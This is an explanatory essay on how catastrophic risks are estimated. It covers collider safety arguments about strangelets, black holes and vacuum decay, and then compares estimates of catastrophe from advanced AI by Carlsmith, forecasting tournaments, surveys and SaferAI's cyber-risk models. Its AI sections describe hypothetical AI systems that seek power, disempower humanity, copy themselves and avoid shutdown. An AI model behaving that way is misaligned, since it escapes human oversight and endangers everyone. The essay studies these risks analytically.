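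Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, also pointed out that the Moon could have survived cosmic rays even if RHIC's strangelets were deadly. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the collision throws its products forward at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would probably break up when it hit other nuclei.

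They closed this gap by using the rare head-on collisions between two cosmic rays in space. Any slow strangelets from these would drift until a new star swept them up, and would then destroy the star in an explosion like a supernova. If p is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a dangerous slow strangelet, a typical star would have collected about 10¹⁶ × p of them. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year, averaged over 10 billion years. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and would have noticed a new kind of explosion that was half as common. Strangelets must therefore destroy fewer than 0.0025 stars a year in such a galaxy, so p must be below 10⁻¹⁹. With 20 billion collisions a year at RHIC, the chance of making a dangerous strangelet is below 2 in a billion per year.

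This argument has a loophole too, as Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged. At Brookhaven, a strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second would have time to come to rest and start growing, but in space it might decay long before a star formed. They concluded that worst-case reasoning leaves "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit", but they didn't think this mattered much. The assumptions needed to escape the limits seemed contrived to them, and none made dangerous strangelets more likely.

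That defence relies again on theory, which the natural evidence was supposed to support. Dar and colleagues admitted that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for the lead collisions planned at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. By simple scaling, the limit on the risk there would be about 1 in 10,000 a year. They advised improving this limit, and noted that it would be about 100 billion times stronger if iron produces strangelets as readily as lead does.

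### How small is small enough?

Kent objected to the claim that the limits drawn from nature were reassuring by themselves, though he did not dispute the theoretical case against strangelets. Over ten years, Dar's limit on the risk comes to 2 in 100 million. Multiplied by the 6 billion people then alive, that allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would authorise an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

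The first version of the report by Jaffe's committee said that limits on the risk inferred from the Moon's survival, one of them about 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized this description, the committee withdrew it and said in the revised version that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent complained that the US government had approved RHIC based partly on the original, and that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it in 2003. Dar's group had said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but at their upper limit on the risk, the expected number of catastrophes over that time is one.

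For comparison, Kent used British rules for radioactive waste, which aim to keep the risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. For an accident that would kill everyone on Earth, the same standard requires a risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or about 10⁻²² if it also counts future generations. Some of those involved at CERN, the European laboratory that runs the LHC, and at Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk with that of a devastating asteroid impact, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

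Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. The result would be absurd as a forecast, but 120 deaths is the worst that the limit permits, and Kent writes that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. His calculation shows that the limits alone could not justify the experiment, without showing that the experiment was dangerous.

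### Why our own survival is weak evidence

The cosmic-ray argument also assumes that we would know if a natural collision had ended in disaster. If cosmic rays had destroyed all but one of a thousand planets like ours, the inhabitants of the last planet would look back on billions of years without a catastrophe. The inhabitants of a universe where no planet was ever in danger would too, so neither group could use its own planet's survival to tell which universe it lives in.

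Only survivors can examine the evidence. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that this selection effect weakens many earlier limits on the risk of catastrophe. According to Ord and colleagues, RHIC had by then run for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report.

Physicists can avoid survivorship bias by looking at objects whose destruction we would have lived to see. The other planets of the solar system have not collapsed, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. This evidence addresses most strangelet and black hole scenarios. It doesn't help with vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light, so we couldn't see it destroy anything else before it reached us.

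For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes strike each region of space at random, once every τ years on average, the chance that a region survives for a time t is:

P(survival) = e^(−t/τ)

If planet-destroying catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached their region, and a planet that formed as late as ours would be unusual. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that the average time between catastrophes is more than 1.1 billion years, which they rounded to at most one catastrophe in a billion years. As they read the Brookhaven report, it showed that natural collisions were at least a thousand times likelier to cause a disaster than accelerators, so they set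 a limit of one in a trillion per year for accelerators.

Kent objects in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their formula counts dangers from the Big Bang onwards, although a strangelet or an asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. If only existing planets are at risk, the date of the Earth's formation doesn't show how often planets are destroyed. Kent is right about most of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom list. But his objection doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would stop later planets from forming and is the danger for which they most needed the argument.

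Kent's second objection is harder to answer. He says that, on conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven analysis supports a factor of only ten, not a thousand. The limit would then be one in 10 billion a year. The table lists the main limits and their weak points.

| Danger | Evidence from nature | Stated limit | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | Past cosmic-ray collisions | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ over ten years, for gold | Nobody could have observed a disaster |
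| Strangelets (Jaffe and colleagues) | The Moon | From 2 × 10⁻¹¹ over ten years to no limit | Fast strangelets may break up |
| Strangelets (Dar and colleagues) | Supernova rate | 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year | Strangelets may decay before a star forms |
| All collider disasters (Tegmark and Bostrom) | Planets, old stars and the Earth's late formation | 10⁻¹² a year | The thousandfold margin over accelerators |

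Tegmark and Bostrom stress that their limit does not apply to disasters that only technology makes possible, such as a release of engineered microbes. These disasters have no natural counterparts to count, so the argument cannot put an upper bound on their likelihood.

### Three arguments about black holes

A black hole forms when enough mass is squeezed into a small enough space, and Jaffe's committee found that RHIC fell short of that point by a factor of about 10²². In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 two groups showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at short distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's assumptions. The factor of 10²² left ample room for errors in the inputs, but the calculation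 would not hold if its theory of gravity was wrong.

CERN's next report, in 2003, relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which black holes should evaporate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004, and CERN commissioned further work. That work led to *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), which makes three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it fails.

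The first argument is that any black hole made in a collider should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Several separate derivations lead to Hawking radiation, through which black holes lose mass. More generally, under quantum mechanics an object will decay unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law prevents the decay of a black hole made from ordinary particles.

Even if black holes made by colliding quarks didn't decay, they would usually carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would stop charged black holes made by cosmic rays, so they should already have collected many of them, and both still exist. The danger remains only if black holes lose their charge without decaying. But the two processes follow from similar quantum principles, so it would be odd for one to happen without the other.

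The last argument supposes that the LHC could make stable, neutral black holes. Those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, but the LHC might make a few slow enough to stay. How fast one grew would depend on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to become dangerous. If it is more, growth could be faster. But white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap black holes made by cosmic rays, and any distance above about 1.5 nanometres would have let those black holes destroy stars that have survived for a billion years or more. Every possible distance is therefore either too short for dangerous growth or ruled out by the stars. To avoid understating the risk, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest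 in the stars.

The chance that all three arguments fail is a product:

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fail)

Multiplying purely illustrative values of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 gives a combined probability of one in a million. Shared assumptions usually weaken a set of arguments like this, but here they help, because if the quantum principles behind Hawking radiation are wrong, black holes are also less likely to lose their charge, which strengthens the second argument.

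Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, looked for a case that the safety arguments did not cover. He described black holes that decay slowly instead of at once, take in matter as fast as their own radiation allows, and emit enough of it to harm the Earth or the area around CERN. Existing observations of stars would not reveal them. Plaga accepted Giddings and Mangano's technical results and disputed only their starting assumptions.

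*Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), written within weeks, replied that Plaga's scenario was inconsistent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* says the reply addressed only some of his arguments. Like the short-lived strangelet, Plaga's black hole would last just long enough to be dangerous on Earth without leaving traces in the sky. A critic can usually devise such an object, but it deserves weight only if known physics allows it, and deciding that requires theory.

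### Should the safety report have been the last word?

Ord and colleagues applied their formula for flawed arguments to these reports. They counted about 30 steps in Dar's paper. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one is:

P(not A) = 1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

This is more than a million times the limit of 2 in a billion. Flaws would add less than that limit to the risk only if the chance of disaster given a flaw, P(X|not A), were below about 7 in 10 million.

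"Probing the Improbable" tests the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) by working backwards from a tolerable loss. If society accepted 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. That limit applies to the chance that the safety argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. The paper finds no reason to assume such a low value without a further argument, and concludes that the LHC safety report should not be the final word.

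An accident during the LHC's construction supports doubts about how reliably review catches errors. In 2007 a magnet unit built by Fermilab, an American laboratory, blew apart in a test. The designers had missed what Fermilab's director called "some very simple balance of forces", and so had four engineering reviews.

CERN's safety reviewers were also close to the project. All five members of the assessment group, including Mangano and John Ellis, worked in CERN's theory division. Ellis said in 2010 that the reviews were "a foregone conclusion" and had no scientific motivation, though he thought the public physics community was entitled to see CERN defend its arguments.

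The physicists' best reply is that a flaw in a safety argument does not create a hazard, so the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong, P(X|not A), may still be very small. A black hole disaster would also require extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes that neither decay nor keep their charge, and some reason why such black holes have not destroyed dense stars. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), CERN's official report, adds that particles which can combine into a black hole must also be able to emerge from one. Jaffe and colleagues had argued earlier that no one can set a limit on the risk if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

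This makes the 0.15% target easier to meet than it sounds. Someone who gave each of the four strangelet conditions a one in ten chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. The conditions are not fully independent, since all four depend on the same theory of quarks, but the example shows that fairly high probabilities for each condition can still give an estimate below 0.15%.

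The safety argument can't show that the risk meets Kent's standard of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the annual chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below one in 100 billion, and nobody can defend such a precise guess. The physicists had a good case that the danger was remote, but the decision also depended on how much of this kind of risk is tolerable. That question is for the public as well as physicists, so Ord and colleagues were right to ask for a wider group to consider it.

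### What years of running have shown

The LHC started up in 2008 and by 2015 was colliding protons at 13 trillion electronvolts, close to the 14 trillion it was designed for. The Earth's survival since then is very little evidence about the risk. Nobody would be here to record a disaster, so the selection effect applies to the collider's history as well as the planet's. Even without that problem, 15 years free of disaster would show with 95% confidence only that the annual risk is below about 20%. A trapped black hole might also grow so slowly that it would take far longer than 15 years to have any noticeable effect.

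Black holes that decayed as Hawking predicted would emit distinctive sprays of particles, and detecting them would have directly confirmed the first of the three arguments. The LHC's detectors have found none. The collider therefore hasn't tested Hawking's prediction, but the absence of these sprays makes it less likely that the machine can produce black holes at all.

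## How are estimates of catastrophe from advanced AI made, and why do they differ?

Physicists could argue that colliders were safe because stars and moons had survived similar collisions. People who estimate the danger from advanced AI have no such record. Some multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to disaster, some collect judgements from panels, and some model particular kinds of attack.

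Estimates of the chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity commonly run from about 0.1% to 20%, far above the collider risk limit of 2 in a billion a year that Kent objected to. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed reasonable. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

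### Six premises multiplied together

The best-known calculation is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He worries that a capable AI system with the wrong goals might try to take power from people and keep it, because power helps with almost any goal. He divided this scenario into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

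| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
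| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The first probability came from forecasts of AI progress and the rest from Carlsmith's own judgement. For example, he gave premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, mainly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings and thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes.

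In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without publishing new values for the premises. Small changes to the premises can double the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten points gives 1.8%, so two people with fairly similar views on every premise could differ almost sevenfold. Carlsmith's reviewers differed far more, with totals from well below 1% to more than 75%.

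### Does multiplying bias the answer?

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the estimate too low. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each added step tends to lower the result. Someone who never gives a step more than a 90% chance can give a six-step argument at most 53%, and a twelve-step version of the same argument at most 28%.

Forecasters also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite the warnings, the world probably handles such problems badly, which makes premise 5 more likely than it seems today. A forecaster who overlooks this will set its probability too low.

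Carlsmith acknowledges both problems. He also notes that his total is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He tried to reduce the bias by restating the argument with fewer premises, but points out that a shorter list can hide how many things have to go wrong.

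The opposite complaint is that the probabilities of the steps are too high. Carlsmith himself gives two reasons to suspect this. His scenario is "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks predictions of that type usually fail. He also discusses it mostly with people who already worry about AI.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the reasoning behind the premises. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power. The paper argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, and that the leading defences of the claim don't establish that version. If a reader responded by halving the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5, the total would fall from 5.1% to 0.6%.

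Both objections can be right, since multiplying probabilities can lower the final estimate even if worried forecasters set the individual probabilities too high. The calculation doesn't show which effect is larger.

People also disagree about how to handle uncertainty in the inputs. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates replaced single values with ranges and got a best estimate of about 1.6%. He thought it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%. Readers discussing the work online argued about his use of the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is 1%, while their ordinary average is 5.05%.

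Whether to use an arithmetic or a geometric mean depends on what the range represents. If one person thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, their overall estimate must be the arithmetic mean, 5.05%. A geometric mean is easier to defend for combining estimates from different people. Bates's 3% figure is therefore compatible with a higher overall risk, because a minority of very dangerous possibilities can account for most of it.

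### A tournament of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament brought together experts on various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", people who had predicted short-range events unusually well, and asked them about those threats.

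The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. These figures appear in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and a quarter giving 0.25% or less.

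The participants had months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting what the others would say. The eightfold gap between the two medians remained. The organisers reported that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants.

A few more years of AI progress would not easily show who was right, because the participants most worried about AI gave unusually high estimates only for distant dates.

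### Looking for questions that would change minds

To find out what the disagreement was about, the Forecasting Research Institute then ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants in two camps. The concerned camp, made up of experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

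The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. Such questions are hard to find. Nobody can expect new evidence to raise their own estimate on average, because anyone who expects a higher estimate later should raise it now. An answer can bring two sides' estimates closer only if it surprises at least one side.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that the leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the two camps, or one percentage point out of 20. Neither camp moved much towards the other during the project.

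The sceptics and the concerned camp agreed far more on a broader question about harm from AI, which covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned camp 40%. Much of the dispute was about how soon the harm would come and whether it would amount to an existential catastrophe.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, presented the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. The 5% figure applies to one small group and to questions that 22 people thought of in 2023, so better questions may exist.

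### The newest panels

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier.

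The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures. Across three wordings of the question combined, 26% of respondents put the chance at a quarter or more. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and people who worry about AI may have been keener to answer. The survey team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because they now publish less in the journals and conferences from which the team drew its names.

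Two groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked a panel of experts about a much nearer date, 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, sharing their reasons anonymously between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the highest figures, including 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 18% for concentration of power.

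Such figures can't simply be added up, because one disaster could easily count under several headings, as when a system with dangerous capabilities carries out a cyberattack. If the five highest risks that NDTV Profit lists were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. If they all covered the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%.

The table sets these panels beside Carlsmith's estimate.

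| Estimate | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 5%, later more than 10% |
| Tournament, 2022, AI experts | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022, superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023, concerned | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
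| Adversarial collaboration, 2023, sceptics | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | No date | 10% (median) |
| MIT panel, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable social damage | 2030 | 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |

### Models of particular attacks

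Since 2025 several groups have tried to calculate AI risks more as engineers calculate reactor risks, by following a chain of events from its start to the final harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method developed at SaferAI, a French non-profit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

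expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Modest help from AI at every stage of a crime can greatly increase the total harm, because the effects multiply. Suppose 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by half, the loss grows about fivefold, to $101 million.

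The SaferAI team first estimated the losses without AI, using expert advice and reports on past attacks. To estimate how much AI would change each quantity in that estimate, they used two sets of test problems in computer security and asked what an attacker could do with an AI system able to solve problems of a given difficulty. They invited 43 security experts to answer, and nine accepted. Even one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, required 50 estimates from each expert.

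For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts. One human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values.

The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, meaning fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. The estimates fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large firms. Part of that fall came from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those used for attacks without AI. This excluded some of the very costly cases and lowered the average.

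In the one scenario that both humans and the language model estimated, their probabilities of success differed by less than 6% on average, but the model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase was in places more than ten times the model's. Murray and his colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and this gap alone would justify their warning.

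Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use broader categories. They ask assessors to choose from bands of probability that each span a wide range. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, their formula is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1% gives 0.05%. Wide bands avoid false precision, but someone still has to choose them. One reason the choice may be poor, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), is that an expert may overestimate a danger that has recently been in the news.

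*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these methods after a workshop with 22 experts. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If every step of an attack has to succeed, ignoring this link makes the attack look less likely than it is. The same mistake made the failure of several backup generators look too unlikely. Measuring the links takes a lot of work, because a model with five inputs has 10 pairs and one with ten inputs has 45.

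The models also cover only the scenarios their builders included, so Jackson and colleagues think many of them give lower bounds on the risk. Scenarios are easiest to list for cybersecurity, where modellers can start from a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Nobody has compiled an equivalent for loss of control over AI.

We can therefore learn little from these models about the catastrophes in the table above. They estimate dollars lost to kinds of crime that already happen, and the quality of their inputs depends on experience with those crimes. Their main advantage is that critics can dispute a particular number, such as the count of ransomware groups, without rejecting the whole estimate.

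### Definitions, timing, mechanism and priors

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of catastrophe. The MIT panel counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, which is less than the $160 billion Carlsmith gives as the cost of Hurricane Katrina. California's law on advanced AI sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a catastrophe from its permanent consequences, which it lists as extinction, the lasting loss of civilisation's capacities and the lasting loss of human control. If Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three after a catastrophe, then:

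P(catastrophe with permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

The paper describes its formula as an accounting identity, not an estimate of risk. But it shows that the MIT panel's 21.5% need not contradict the superforecasters' 0.38%. If humanity avoided permanent loss after 99% of such catastrophes, the panel's figure would imply only about a 0.2% chance of permanent loss. Permanent loss could also happen gradually, without any catastrophe, and an estimate that covers only sudden disasters leaves that out.

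Even for a single kind of harm, the probability depends on whether it is measured per use or per year. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes the chance that one use of an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one use does so during a year. If one conversation in 10 million leads to the harm, and people have 100 million conversations a year, the harm is almost certain to happen at least once that year.

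Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the difference between estimates. If the relevant systems were certain to exist by 2070, and Carlsmith's other premises stayed the same, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. Forecasts of AI progress also depend on how the question is worded. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they put the 50% date at 2098.

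Most of the large differences must therefore come from elsewhere. People disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, including whether capable systems would seek power, whether their makers would notice in time, and whether a serious accident would lead to a better response or to a worse accident. Carlsmith's premises 3 to 5 cover these questions, and together they lower his final estimate about tenfold.

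The remaining source of disagreement is the participants' priors, the probabilities they start from before considering the evidence about AI. A forecaster might start from the fact that no technology has wiped out humanity, or that people have never shared the planet with anything more intelligent than themselves. In a follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

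Shared evidence closes such a gap slowly. Suppose both camps in the adversarial collaboration saw evidence that was ten times as likely with a catastrophe coming as without one. The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the concerned camp's from 20% to about 71%. The ratio between the estimates would shrink, but the gap in percentage points would grow much larger, even though both camps had updated correctly.

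titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers whether past data could supply a neutral starting point. Deaths caused by AI so far are too few to give a good trend, and extrapolating from them would probably produce a very low risk of extinction. But the result would describe today's AI, whereas the worry is about systems that nobody has built yet.

### Are the figures too unreliable for policy?

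Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities of extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing sufficiently like extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but no such theory covers technical progress and government. The third is to rely on a forecaster's judgement, which they regard as guesswork in this case.

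In their view, a good track record doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster can have one and still make large errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one in a million chance by a factor of 10,000. The two would give different forecasts on only a small share of questions, and each of those questions would affect their scores very little. By their calculation, identifying the better forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

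They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

Their point about track records holds for very small probabilities but is weaker against the estimates in dispute here. If there were 30 past cases comparable to advanced AI, and none had ended in catastrophe, a true rate of 1% would produce that record about three times in four, and a rate of 20% about once in 800. It would be fairly easy to choose between those rates if such cases existed, but nobody agrees on what would count as one.

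Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities in policy, arguing that stating them makes people accountable for their predictions about AI progress and complements other tools such as scenario planning. She works for the forecasting website Metaculus, so she has an interest in the matter. Her argument is most convincing for near-term predictions, which Narayanan and Kapoor also find useful. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and needs no record of past cases. But they had already accepted that one can give a unique event a probability, and objected that these particular probabilities lack support.

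A reader of the essay raised a more serious objection, asking how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, a political principle that people can accept or reject whatever they think of the forecasts.

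Estimates of AI risk also depend on what they assume about efforts to reduce it. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out efforts to deflect the asteroid, but an estimate of AI risk has to include human activity because people build the AI. Companies also work on controlling their systems as part of making a usable product, so there is no clear case of "AI without safety measures" to compare with. When the MIT panel's experts assumed cost-effective safety measures, the number of risks they rated above 10% fell from 18 to five.

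The possibility that an argument is flawed also affects these estimates differently from those for colliders. Ord and colleagues showed that it can raise a one in a billion estimate a thousandfold, but it tends to move a moderate estimate only part of the way towards what the reader would otherwise believe. Someone who thinks Carlsmith's argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, arrives at 3%. Someone who would otherwise see no risk at all would have to give the argument less than a 2% chance of being sound to get below 0.1%.

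Even the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, while Kent objected to 120 for colliders. A government could justify cheap precautions at any of the estimates in the table. The case for a costly measure, such as halting the development of more capable systems, would depend heavily on whether the risk was 0.1% or 20%.

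## Which of these tests can be applied to estimates of AI catastrophe?

Researchers could try to narrow the gap between these estimates with the tests used on nuclear winter, ice cliffs, reactors and colliders. They could check shorter-term predictions, study near misses, bring in outside reviewers, compare models on the same inputs and count how often similar events have occurred naturally. Each test needs a particular kind of evidence, and for AI some of that evidence is partial and some doesn't exist.

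### A forecast of timing

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. The group also published a model of when AI would reach an earlier stage, the "superhuman coder", which does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The model forecasts a date and gives no probability of catastrophe, but it is a useful case because outsiders could read its code and events have begun to test it.

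One version of the model extends a measure from METR called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete 80% of the time. The forecasters set it at 15 minutes in 2025 and assumed that it would double in 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then:

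months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However many times the time horizon doubles, the total time needed never exceeds 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years. The computational physicist titotal pointed this out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The curve also reduces the effect of disagreements on the forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, while the other, Nikola Jurkovic, thought 1.5 months was enough. Reaching the longer horizon would take about 28 months more than reaching the shorter one with steady doubling, but about 8 months more on the accelerating curve.

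A Reddit user tested the model with an absurd starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

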